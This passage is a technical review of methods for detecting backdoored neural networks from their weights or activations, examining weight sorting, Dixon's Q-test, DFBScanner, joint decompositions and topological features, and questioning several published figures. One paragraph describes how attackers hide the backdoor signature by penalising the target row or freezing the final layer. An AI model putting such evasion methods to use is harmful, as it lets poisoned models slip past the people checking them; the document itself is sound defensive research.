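4. Train a logistic regression on each array alone and keep the 25 arrays that best identify poisoned networks held out from training.
5. For each remaining coordinate $k$, compute $|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5|$, which measures how well that coordinate alone separates poisoned from clean networks, and keep the best 1,000.
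6. Train the final logistic regression on those 1,000 coordinates.

The selection in step 4 prevents large arrays from crowding out small but informative ones. A normalisation layer might have 64 parameters while a fully connected layer has a million, so a direct search for the best 1,000 coordinates could take nearly all of them from the larger layer.

Sorting improves or worsens detection depending on how training started. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used networks trained from random weights, with attacks designed to evade detection. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 on its CIFAR-10 ResNets, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers trained on German traffic signs. In the September 2022 TrojAI round, the networks shared a pretrained starting point, which presumably kept their hidden units in the same order. Sorting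 discarded useful information there, lowering the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. Oddly, the sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 on the test networks that NIST withheld in that round.

Sorting also helped the detector recognise CNNs poisoned with an unfamiliar trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on CNNs poisoned with one trigger and tested on those poisoned with the other had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.99 with sorting, and 0.45 or 0.47 without. Sorting made little difference in the object-detection round where ICSI's features scored 0.75. The linear detector scored 0.52 without sorting and 0.53 with it, while the best competing entry reached 0.93.

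Because each architecture has its own classifier, networks of one architecture can't help train the classifier for another. Huster and colleagues split a TrojAI language round into nine combinations of task and architecture. The round had 210 training networks, or about 23 per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding networks from the released test set raised the average AUC to 0.77.

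Chance explains part of the difficulty. If a weight is unrelated to poisoning, the probability that it perfectly separates 11 poisoned networks from 12 clean ones is about 1 in 676,000. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, so about 17 of them would do so by chance if they varied independently. With 25 networks of each kind, such coincidences are very unlikely. The method generally needed about 50 training networks per architecture, roughly the average in NIST's August 2020 round, and it cannot produce a classifier for an architecture with no labelled networks.

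Taking, say, 100 evenly spaced quantiles from each sorted array could in principle make the arrays comparable across widths. StatNN does this with five quantiles. However, this loses the fine detail that sorting was meant to keep, and the quantiles would still shift with width, as they did in the tiny network.

### The final layer as a shared reference point

Every image classifier ends in a layer with one row of weights per class, whatever the rest of its architecture. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argue that poisoning makes the target class's row stand out from the others. Let $z$ be the features entering the final layer, which are never negative if they come from a ReLU. When the network trains on an image, the row for class $i$ changes by

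$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the image's label is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$. The factor $y_i-\hat y_i$ is positive only for images labelled $i$. An ordinary row therefore gains multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of all the others. The attacker, however, has given the target label to triggered images from every class. These images still contain most of their original features, so the target row gains from all the classes, and its average weight should rise.

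To detect this, Fields and colleagues average each row and sort the averages from smallest, $\bar w_{(1)}$, to largest, $\bar w_{(C)}$, where $C$ is the number of classes. They then apply Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

$$Q = \frac{\bar w_{(C)}-\bar w_{(C-1)}}{\bar w_{(C)}-\bar w_{(1)}}.$$

Suppose the row averages of a five-class network are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.09. Then $Q = 0.08/0.11 = 0.73$. If the largest average were 0.02, $Q$ would be 0.25. The defender can compare $Q$ with published tables without needing any labelled networks. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence.

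$Q$ represents any classifier with at least three classes as a single number. It stays the same when the classes or final features are reordered, the whole final layer is multiplied by a positive constant, or the same amount is added to every class's score. Rescaling individual ReLU features and compensating in the final layer changes $Q$, because it alters how much each feature counts in the row averages. $Q$ also depends on the number of classes, since more classes usually leave a smaller gap between the top two averages relative to the full range.

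Fields and colleagues tested 174 poisoned and 502 clean TrojAI networks from seven families, including ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and VGG. With a single threshold of 0.38 for all seven families, the test missed 2% of the networks poisoned with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. This is good evidence that the final layer is comparable across architectures, although they chose the threshold using the same networks they scored. For photographic-filter triggers, their text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but their table gives 16.3%. The higher figure fits better with their remark that more of these networks had low values of $Q$.

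$Q$ perfectly separated 40 poisoned networks from 20 clean ones, all with the same CNN architecture and trained on German traffic signs. The signature appeared whether the target class had 210 training images or 2,250, so an oversized class does not explain it. The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages, where poisoning also raised the target row's average, but from such a low starting point that the row still didn't stand out. The derivation also assumes one target class, so an all-to-all attack may leave no single outlier.

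### Combining many final-layer measurements

The Q-test did much worse in a larger test by Yu and colleagues, who ran it on 1,200 poisoned and 210 clean networks and chose the best threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. It detected 64% of the poisoned networks and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it detected every poisoned GoogLeNet, but it failed on PreActResNet-18, a ResNet variant.

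Training can favour the target class without raising its average weight. In a ResNet-18 poisoned with a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the target class had the largest bias but an unremarkable average weight. In other networks, the average was also ordinary, but the spread or tails of the weights in the target class's row changed. The effect depends on both the architecture and the trigger.

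DFBScanner, the detector that Yu and colleagues propose, therefore takes up to 62 measurements of the final layer for each class. They include the mean, variance and norm of the class's row, its bias, and how far its direction differs from the other rows, along with measures of how unusual each value is among the classes. Averaging the measurements gives one score per class, and so a vector $u$ with as many entries as there are classes. The detector compares it with the average vector $\bar u$ of known clean networks and flags the network if their cosine similarity is too low:

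$$\frac{u\cdot\bar u}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert\bar u\rVert} < \lambda.$$

If so, the class with the highest score is the suspected target. On the same 1,410 networks, DFBScanner caught 97.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, in about a millisecond per network. On a fuller set of 4,320 poisoned and 382 clean networks, it caught the same share of poisoned networks but wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. It did worst on CIFAR-10, catching 80% of poisoned VGG-16s and 66% of poisoned six-convolution CNNs. Yu and colleagues think the trace in those networks is spread over several fully connected layers and so is weaker in the last.

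The results cover twelve architectures but provide little evidence about a shared representation. The most accurate version selects its measurements and sets $\lambda$ separately for each architecture and dataset, using a further 160 clean and 864 poisoned networks. The vector $u$ also has 10 entries for CIFAR-10 and 43 for German traffic signs, and its third entry refers to a different class in each. Yu and colleagues also tested the detector without labelled networks. They mixed one to three poisoned networks with clean ones of the same architecture and dataset, then flagged the networks least similar to the rest. The detector found nearly all the poisoned networks, with at most one false alarm per dataset, but this approach still requires a collection of networks with the same architecture, most of them clean.

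An attacker who knows about these methods can defeat them. Fields and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the target row's average close to the others. The penalty hid the signature and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points, but it also pushed many of the row's weights to nearly the same small negative value, which is easy to spot in a plot. Freezing the final layer leaves no such pattern. The attacker trains a clean network, freezes its last layer and retrains everything before it on poisoned data. Since the final layer is identical to the clean network's, no statistic computed from it alone can reveal the poisoning. DFBScanner caught only 11.7% of such networks on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on German traffic signs. Freezing the layer lowered accuracy by two to three points and trigger success by eight to nine points.

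## Random projection and joint decomposition across models

Random projection represents a layer with a fixed number of values, each a random combination of all the layer's weights. Summary statistics also have a fixed length, but they discard most of the information in the layer. Hossain and Oates built a poisoning detector using random projection in 2022 and extended it in two 2024 papers. They project every layer to the same length, then decompose all the networks in a collection jointly to bring out patterns common to many of them. They say the method works with a wide range of architectures.

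For $K$ networks, the 2022 version has five steps:

1. Take $L$ layers from each network, flatten each layer's weights and project them to $R = 2{,}000$ numbers.
2. Stack the projected layers of network $k$ as the rows of a matrix $W^{[k]}$ of size $L \times 2{,}000$.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the rows with fewer weighted sums of them. Keeping enough sums to preserve 90% of the variance gives a matrix $X^{[k]}$ of size $N \times 2{,}000$.
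4. Decompose $X^{[1]},\dots,X^{[K]}$ jointly, which gives network $k$ a new matrix $S^{[k]}$, also $N \times 2{,}000$.
5. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to classify the networks from $S^{[k]}$.

The method reduces an MNIST network from 281,034 parameters to 6×2,000 numbers, and then to 4×2,000. Hossain and Oates count each row of $S^{[k]}$ as one feature, but a decision tree splits on single numbers, and they do not explain how the forest uses a row of 2,000.

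### Projecting a layer to 2,000 numbers

Let $w$ be a layer's weights, written as a vector of $n$ numbers. The projection multiplies $w$ by a matrix $G$ with $R$ rows and $n$ columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}\,G\,w.$$

Each of the $R$ results is a random weighted sum of all the weights in the layer. The MNIST network's first fully connected layer shrinks from 262,144 weights to 2,000 numbers. Its first convolution has only 400 weights, so the projection makes that layer's vector longer.

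The reason to expect random sums to keep anything useful is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As Freksen explains in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021), it applies to any $m$ vectors of the same length and any error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Some map to roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln m$ dimensions satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

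for every pair $x, y$ in the set. A random matrix is very likely to be such a map, so the defender can draw one before seeing any network. The number of dimensions doesn't depend on how long the original vectors were.

*Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Rojo and Nguyen, 2010) states the requirement explicitly as $R \ge 24\ln m/(3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3)$. With $R = 2{,}000$ and 450 networks, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17, so one projection can keep all 101,025 pairwise distances within 17% of their true values. Most distances are preserved more closely than that. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021) gives an upper bound of about 2% on the chance that a given pair's squared distance is off by more than 10%.

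These errors are relative to the distance between two networks, which may be far larger than the change caused by poisoning. Suppose the same layer in two networks gives two vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other, and poisoning has shifted one of them by 0.1 in a direction that indicates poisoning. After projection to 2,000 numbers, estimates of the difference in that direction are typically off by about 0.32, three times the shift. The lemma guarantees that projection roughly preserves the distances between networks, but a small shift from poisoning can still be lost in the error.

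The distances that random projection preserves can also be misleading, because projection doesn't remove permutation symmetry. The tiny network's vector $(3,-2,1,5)$ is 9.1 away from its reordered copy $(-2,3,5,1)$, which computes the same function, but only 5.7 away from $(3,-2,5,1)$, which computes a different one. A good projection roughly preserves both distances, so the reordered copy still looks less similar to the original than the network that behaves differently.

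### Three joint decompositions

The 2022 detector uses independent vector analysis (IVA) for the decomposition. IVA extends independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the data as mixtures of hidden independent signals, called sources, and tries to recover them. A standard example is separating two voices recorded by two microphones. Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, write the model for $K$ datasets as

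$$X^{[k]} = A^{[k]}S^{[k]}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K,$$

where $S^{[k]}$ holds the $N$ sources of dataset $k$, one per row, and the invertible $N\times N$ matrix $A^{[k]}$ mixes them. The sources within a dataset must be independent of one another, and each may depend on at most one source in any other dataset. In the detector, each network is a dataset and each of the 2,000 projected coordinates is a sample.

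IVA estimates the sources as $Y^{[k]} = D^{[k]}X^{[k]}$. When the samples are independent of one another, it chooses the matrices $D^{[k]}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(y_n^{[k]}\big) - I\big(y_n^{[1]},\dots,y_n^{[K]}\big)\right) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\big|\det D^{[k]}\big|.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a source is, and $I$ is the information that the $n$-th sources of all the networks share. The last term stops the method from lowering the entropy by shrinking every source to nothing. Only $I$ ties source 1 in one network to source 1 in another. Without it, as Anderson and colleagues point out, minimizing the objective is the same as running ICA on each dataset separately, which leaves the sources in arbitrary order.

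Multiset canonical correlation analysis (MCCA), which the later detector adds, looks only for linear relationships. It gives each network a vector $u_k$ and forms the weighted sum $y^{[k]}_v = u_k^\top x^{[k]}_v$ at every coordinate $v$, where $x^{[k]}_v$ is column $v$ of $X^{[k]}$. The goal is for these sums to rise and fall together across networks. Parra (2018), in *Multiset Canonical Correlation Analysis simply explained*, defines the quantity to maximise as

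$$\rho = \frac{1}{K-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{l\neq k} u_k^\top \Sigma_{kl}\,u_l}{\sum_k u_k^\top \Sigma_{kk}\,u_k},$$

where $\Sigma_{kl}$ is the covariance between the rows of networks $k$ and $l$. The solution comes from one eigenvalue problem, $\Sigma u = \lambda \Sigma_0 u$. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains all the blocks $\Sigma_{kl}$, $\Sigma_0$ keeps only the blocks $\Sigma_{kk}$, and $u$ joins all the $u_k$ end to end. The largest $\lambda$ gives the most strongly correlated sums, and later solutions supply further sources. With 1,000 networks and 21 rows each, $\Sigma$ has 21,000 rows and columns.

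Both methods require sample $v$ to correspond to the same thing in every dataset. In brain imaging, where researchers often use these methods, the datasets might be recordings from several people, and sample $v$ might be the same moment of a film they all watched.

Parallel factor analysis 2 (PARAFAC2), also in the later detector, works directly on $W^{[k]}$ without PCA. In the form given by Roald, Schenker and colleagues (2021), in *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes*, the model is

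$$W^{[k]} \approx A\,C^{[k]}\,S^{[k]\top}, \qquad S^{[1]\top}S^{[1]} = S^{[2]\top}S^{[2]} = \dots = S^{[K]\top}S^{[K]}.$$

The $M$ columns of $S^{[k]}$ are patterns across the 2,000 coordinates, and the diagonal matrix $C^{[k]}$ sets how strongly each pattern appears in network $k$. The shared $L\times M$ matrix $A$ sets how much of each pattern goes into each layer. The constraint keeps the patterns' lengths and the angles between them the same across networks, but lets the patterns rotate or reflect from one network to the next. Without this constraint, many different solutions would fit equally well.

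PARAFAC2 assumes that the rows correspond across networks, though it doesn't assume independent sources. If a pattern is twice as strong in the last layer as in the one before, the same ratio must hold in every network. This is plausible for networks that share an architecture, but much less so when the rows are the final 30 layers of a ResNet and of a DenseNet.

### Detection results

In the 2024 paper *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, Hossain and Oates run all three decompositions and stack the results. Each network then has $N$ rows from IVA, $N$ from MCCA and $M$ from PARAFAC2.

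| | MNIST digits | TrojAI image classification | TrojAI object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test networks | 400 and 50 | 1,000 and 100 | 144 and 144 |
| Architectures | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Layers used, $L$ | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Rows after PCA, $N$ | 4 | 21 | 10 |
| PARAFAC2 patterns, $M$ | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rows given to the forest, $2N+M$ | 12 | 46 | 25 |
| AUC with IVA alone | 0.91 | not reported | 0.89 |
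| AUC with all three | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The random forest did better than the alternatives in every test. With all three decompositions, a single decision tree scored 0.92 on MNIST, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training networks, scored 0.95. The method also applies to object-detection networks, not just ordinary classifiers. Those networks had two kinds of trigger, one that makes the network miss an object and one that makes it mislabel an object.

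In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, PARAFAC2 alone was more accurate than IVA alone, IVA was more accurate than MCCA, and the combination was more accurate than any of them. In their 2022 ablation, Hossain and Oates found that leaving out PCA lowered the AUC considerably, and that 4 rows on MNIST and 10 on object detection worked better than fewer or more.

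The MNIST numbers are hard to reconcile with the architecture. The 2022 paper lists six layers, but two of them are pooling layers, which have no weights. If these layers are the six rows of $W^{[k]}$, two rows are all zeros, so four components would keep 100% of the variance instead of 90%. The two extra rows in the six-component version would be empty. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* calls the architecture LeNet-5, an early digit-reading CNN, but reports the same number of networks, accuracy and attack success rate.

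The MNIST test is also easy because every poisoned network has the same trigger and the same target class, 9. The classes are presumably in the same order in all 450 networks, so the output weights for class 9 always occupy the same positions in the flattened layer. If poisoning raises the average of these weights, as Fields and colleagues argue it should, their sum rises regardless of the order of the hidden units, and a projection can preserve that rise if it is large enough. The detector could therefore achieve a high AUC without comparing hidden units, so a high AUC here is weak evidence that it would detect poisoning with a different target class.

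For larger networks, PCA may remove this kind of signal. It keeps the directions with the most variance, and after random projection a layer's variance depends on the sum of its squared weights. With the usual starting weights for ReLU networks, the first fully connected layer in an MNIST network would account for about 90% of the variance and the output layer for less than 2%. PCA reduces the TrojAI classification networks from 30 rows to 21. Unless an earlier step rescales the layers, PCA is likely to discard those with the smallest sums of squared weights first, which could easily include a five-class output layer.

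### Whether coordinates correspond across architectures

The lemma applies only to vectors of the same length projected by the same matrix. The last convolution in ResNet-50 has 1,048,576 weights and the last one in DenseNet-121 has 36,864, so no single matrix can multiply both. If the defender draws two independent matrices $G_1$ and $G_2$, each coordinate is a random sum of the ResNet's weights in one projection and an unrelated random sum of the DenseNet's weights in the other. The expected dot product of $G_1x$ and $G_2y$ is zero for any weight vectors $x$ and $y$, so even if two layers had learned exactly the same filters, their projections would be no more alike than random noise.

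The defender could instead draw one wide matrix and use only its first 36,864 columns for the smaller layer. This gives the same result as padding that layer with zeros before projecting it, so it has the same mismatched positions that made padding unsuitable. Random projection makes the vectors the same length, but their coordinates still don't have a common meaning.

This undermines IVA and MCCA, which rely on coordinates that correspond. Anderson and colleagues prove that IVA puts the sources in the same order in every dataset only if no two sources both split into the same two independent groups of datasets. If the ResNets' projections are independent of the DenseNets', every source splits this way. IVA might then align the ResNets with one another and the DenseNets with one another, but source 1 in the ResNets could correspond to source 3 in the DenseNets, or to none.

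Networks with the same architecture can have a similar problem. If they share a projection matrix, the correlation between their projected layers roughly equals the cosine of the angle between the original weight vectors. That cosine may be close to zero for networks that were trained from different random starts and whose hidden units are in unrelated orders. IVA can then do no more than ICA applied to each network separately. ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources when the samples are independent. Random sums of many weights are very nearly Gaussian, so almost any rotation of the sources would fit equally well.

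In PARAFAC2, $C^{[k]}$ could stay the same when the projection changes. If a defender rotates the 2,000 coordinates of one network, $S^{[k]}$ can absorb the rotation without changing $A$ or $C^{[k]}$, so the $M$ numbers in $C^{[k]}$ depend only on the layers' norms and the angles between them. However, the detector gives the forest $S^{[k]}$, not $C^{[k]}$. Using $C^{[k]}$ might not help much, because independent projections make a network's layers nearly perpendicular whatever their weights. That leaves little besides each layer's norm, and Huster and colleagues' forest reached only 64% accuracy using norms.

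Even so, the detector scored 0.96 on a TrojAI set that mixed ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. It may not have needed a common space to do this, because a tree could probably separate the three architectures by layer size and apply different rules to each. With 1,000 training networks, each architecture would have about 333 examples, far more than the 50 or so that Huster and colleagues generally needed to train a separate linear detector. All three architectures appeared in training, so this result can't show whether the detector learned one shared rule or three separate ones.

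### Transfer between MNIST and TrojAI

The only test on architectures absent from training is a transfer experiment in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*. Hossain and Oates trained the forest on one image-classification collection and tested it on the other.

| Training networks | Test networks | AUC | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | MNIST | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| MNIST | TrojAI | 0.66 | 0.59 |
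| Both | MNIST | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Both | TrojAI | 0.94 | 0.35 |

They conclude that detectors trained on the more complex TrojAI networks "excel" on MNIST but that the reverse does not hold. An AUC of 0.75 is far below the 0.98 that the forest reaches when trained on MNIST networks, but it is clearly above chance, so the detector partly transfers.

The evidence that transfer works in only one direction is weak. If half the networks in each test set are poisoned, the margins of error under a standard approximation are about ±0.14 for the 0.75 and ±0.11 for the 0.66. The gap of 0.09 is then about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

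The two collections also differ in several ways, any of which could cause a drop in AUC. The MNIST attack moves one digit to one target, while the TrojAI attacks move all five classes to a common target, and the images, triggers and network depths differ too. It is also unclear how one forest could take input from both collections, because in the main experiments an MNIST network has 12 rows and a TrojAI network has 46. Hossain and Oates do not describe how they matched the two, or whether they decomposed the collections together. If they decomposed them separately, source 1 in one collection may not correspond to source 1 in the other. Compared with training on the matching collection alone, training on both left the MNIST score at 0.98 and lowered the TrojAI score from 0.96 to 0.94.

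### Scoring a new network

A joint decomposition produces sources only for the networks included in it, but a user who downloads a network wants to test it alone. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* and the 2022 paper do not specify whether the test networks were included in the decomposition that produced the training features. Including them would not reveal their labels, but the scores would then measure detection by a defender who receives a whole batch of suspect networks before training the detector.

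One option is to repeat the decomposition each time a network arrives. *tPARAFAC2* (2024) writes the core of the fitting problem as a sum over all datasets, which in the notation here is

$$\min_{A,\,\{C^{[k]}\},\,\{S^{[k]}\}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert W^{[k]} - A\,C^{[k]}S^{[k]\top}\big\rVert_F^2,$$

subject to the constraint on the $S^{[k]}$. Adding one more term can change $A$, and with it the features of every earlier network, so the defender would have to retrain the forest too. Hossain and Oates report 809 seconds for the TrojAI classification set and 2,546 seconds for object detection. Those times are acceptable for a batch, but a defender who repeated the whole process would pay about as much for every new network.

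A cheaper option is to keep the shared parts fixed. For PARAFAC2, the defender keeps $A$ and the common value of $S^{[k]\top}S^{[k]}$, then fits only the new network's $C$ and $S$. For MCCA, Parra's equations give the new vector directly from the old ones, up to scale:

$$u_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \Sigma_{\text{new,new}}^{-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_{\text{new},k}\,u_k.$$

The sum is meaningful only if the coordinates correspond. If the new network has an unseen architecture and its own projection matrix, every covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new},k}$ differs from zero only by chance, and $u_{\text{new}}$ is amplified noise. The published detector includes neither shortcut.

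### Correlating final-layer activations

*TEN-GUARD* (2024) applies the same decompositions to a network's activations instead of its weights. Hossain and Oates feed example images to every network and record the activations of the final layer, because they found that earlier layers made the results worse. After random projection, each network has a matrix with one row per image. They use IVA or PARAFAC2 to extract sources and compare the networks with a $K\times K$ table of correlations between corresponding sources. For IVA, they use only the first source, which correlates most strongly across networks.

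This suits mixed architectures better than weights do. A ResNet and a DenseNet can take the same image as input, and the order of hidden units doesn't affect a network's output. If two networks have the same number of classes, their final layers also have the same size and can share a projection matrix.

The detector flags a network when its source correlates significantly with a poisoned network's source. Hossain and Oates illustrate this with 38 ResNet-50 networks from a TrojAI test set, using IVA:

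| | Flagged as poisoned | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| 22 poisoned networks | 19 | 3 |
| 16 clean networks | 3 | 13 |

IVA's accuracy is (19 + 13)/38 = 0.84. Of the 22 networks it flagged, 19 were poisoned, so precision is 0.86. Recall, the share of poisoned networks caught, is also 0.86 (19 of 22). On the same set, PARAFAC2 scored 0.87 accuracy, 0.90 precision and 0.86 recall. These scores match 19 poisoned networks caught and two false alarms, one fewer than IVA.

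Hossain and Oates describe the rule in two ways. In their method section, they compare a test network with poisoned networks from the training set. In discussing the ResNet-50 case, they compare it with "any other backdoor model", although all 38 networks come from the test set. If the rule used the labels of other test networks, it relied on information that a defender wouldn't have, but if it counted every significant correlation regardless of the other network's label, it needed no labelled networks.

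It is also unclear why clean networks would fail to correlate with poisoned ones. Both kinds classify clean MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy, so their outputs on the same images should be very similar. Hossain and Oates argue that backdoor activations tend to lie in a common subspace, but they do not state that any of the example images contain a trigger. The significance test is also a weak filter, because if $R$ is 2,000 here too, a correlation of only about 0.09 would count as significant among 38 networks, even after their correction for multiple comparisons.

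They also split the networks into two clusters using the mixing matrix $A$ and report silhouette scores between 0.71 and 0.84. A silhouette score measures how compact and well separated clusters are, and the best possible score is 1. It doesn't use the labels, so a high score doesn't show that one cluster is poisoned and the other clean.

The results again give little evidence that the method can compare models across architectures. Hossain and Oates report each architecture separately, and their correlation table contains only ResNet-50s. PARAFAC2 worked moderately well on each architecture. Its accuracy on two TrojAI test sets was 0.87 and 0.87 for ResNet-50, 0.85 and 0.83 for DenseNet-121, and 0.81 and 0.83 for Inception-v3. On ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.88. Correlating a suspect DenseNet with a known poisoned ResNet would have tested the common space directly, and the activations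 would have allowed this comparison.

### How precise the scores are

All three papers give 95% confidence intervals and state the formula for them. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ test networks, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For TEN-GUARD's accuracy of 0.92 on 50 MNIST networks, the formula gives $1.96\sqrt{0.92\times0.08/50} = 0.075$, but the paper reports ±0.06. Most of the other margins don't match the formula either.

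| Detector and test | Score | Test networks | Printed margin | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVA alone, MNIST (AUC) | 0.91 | 50 | ±0.06 | ±0.079 |
| IVA alone, object detection (AUC) | 0.89 | 144 | ±0.09 | ±0.051 |
| All three, MNIST | 0.97 | 50 | ±0.06 | ±0.047 |
| All three, TrojAI classification | 0.96 | 100 | ±0.07 | ±0.038 |
| All three, object detection | 0.96 | 144 | ±0.08 | ±0.032 |
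| TEN-GUARD, MNIST | 0.92 | 50 | ±0.06 | ±0.075 |
| TEN-GUARD, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 50 | ±0.04 | ±0.090 |
| TEN-GUARD, ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 38 | ±0.09 | ±0.107 |

The combined detector's margins are too wide, so its results are more precise than reported, while TEN-GUARD's margin on CIFAR-10 is less than half the correct size. The formula is also meant for accuracies, but the 2022 paper reports the resulting margins for AUCs.

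Some of the accuracies are impossible for one test on 50 networks, where accuracy can only change in steps of 0.02. The combined detector's 0.97 on MNIST would require 48.5 correct answers, and TEN-GUARD's text gives its MNIST accuracy as 92.07%. These could be averages over several runs, but Hossain and Oates do not mention any.

Comparisons with other detectors need the same caution. On MNIST, TEN-GUARD with PARAFAC2 had an AUC of 0.93 against 0.92 for K-Arm, a trigger-reconstruction method, and both had an accuracy of 0.92. With only 50 test networks, the two are effectively tied. The combined detector has a larger lead on TrojAI classification, scoring 0.96 against 0.87 for K-Arm and 0.79 for Universal Litmus Patterns. But the scores for rival methods vary between papers. Neural Cleanse has an AUC of 0.78 on MNIST in two papers and 0.83 in the third, apparently on the same 450 networks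 and with the same running time of 1,346 seconds.

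## Networks turned into graphs

A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges. A graph can represent a network of any depth and width, and can record which weights belong together. Researchers have built such graphs either by joining neurons that respond similarly to the same images or by joining neurons connected by a weight.

### Graphs of correlated neurons

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, reasoned that a poisoned network needs a strong link between the neurons that react to the trigger, often in early layers, and the neurons near the output that produce the target class. The two groups may be many layers apart, so no single weight connects them, but if they are linked, their activations should rise and fall together.

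To look for such links, they feed a set of images to the network and record every neuron's activation on every image. They then compute the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between each pair of neurons and join the pair with an edge of length

$$w_{ij} = 1-\rho_{ij}.$$

Perfectly correlated neurons are at distance 0. A graph of $m$ neurons has $m(m-1)/2$ edges. Reordering the hidden units only renumbers the graph's nodes. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the graph, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change its correlations. Flipping the sign of a tanh unit does change the graph, because each of the unit's correlations $\rho$ with other neurons becomes $-\rho$.

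Larger networks have larger graphs, so Zheng and colleagues summarise the graph with persistent homology, a method for measuring how a shape changes as a threshold rises. At threshold $t$ they keep only the edges with $w_{ij}\le t$, and they fill in every triangle whose three edges are all present. The growing sequence of shapes is a filtration. Two kinds of event matter here:

- At first every neuron is a separate component. Each time an edge joins two components, one of them dies, and the threshold at that moment is its death time.
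- When an edge closes a loop, a cycle is born. It dies when filled triangles cover the loop. Its persistence is its death time minus its birth time.

The two features that best separated poisoned from clean networks were the average death time of the components and the maximum persistence of the cycles:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} d_i, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_c\,(d_c - b_c),$$

where $d_i$ is the threshold of the $i$-th merger, and cycle $c$ is born at $b_c$ and dies at $d_c$. The last component never dies, so the average leaves it out.

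### An example with four neurons

Suppose neuron A is in an early layer, B and C are in the middle, and D is near the output. In the poisoned network, the trigger makes A and D fire together, which raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.55. The other correlations stay the same.

| Pair | Correlation, clean | Length, clean | Correlation, poisoned | Length, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
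| B–C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C–D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A–D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A–C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B–D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the clean network, A and B merge at 0.40, C joins them at 0.50 and D at 0.60, so the average death time is 0.50. The edge A–D closes the loop A–B–C–D at 0.70. At 0.90 the edge A–C splits the loop into two filled triangles, so the loop's persistence is 0.20.

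In the poisoned network, the components merge at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, which lowers the average death time to 0.45. The loop now closes at 0.60, when C–D appears, and still lasts until 0.90, so its persistence is 0.30.

Zheng and colleagues found both shifts when they compared 70 clean and 70 poisoned ResNet-18s trained on MNIST. The poisoned networks had lower average death times and longer-lived cycles, and both differences were significant at the 99% level.

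The evidence for the shortcut itself is weaker. Zheng and colleagues counted how many layers the longest edges in persistent cycles crossed. The average was higher in poisoned networks (p = 0.017), but only about 10 of the 70 had markedly long edges, so the two features may work for some other reason in most networks. They raise the possibility that learning the trigger uses spare capacity, which leaves more neurons active and so more of them correlated.

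### Detection with topological features

The comparison of 140 networks used images with the real trigger, which a defender doesn't have. For the detector, Zheng and colleagues instead make many copies of each of a few clean images and set one randomly chosen pixel in each copy to a random value. The two features still differed between poisoned and clean networks on these inputs. The detector computes twelve topological features for a network of any architecture and passes them to a small fully connected network.

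Zheng and colleagues also prove that birth and death times measured on enough independent inputs are close to their true values. With the bound's two scale constants set to 1, the bound requires about 36,000 inputs per network to get within 0.1 of the true values, with 95% confidence, for 140 networks of 1,496 neurons each. The guarantee doesn't cover the detector, because its inputs are copies of one image that differ in a pixel or two, which are far from independent.

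| Networks | AUC |
|---|---|
| 140 LeNet-5s, MNIST | 0.89 |
| 120 ResNet-18s, MNIST | 0.97 |
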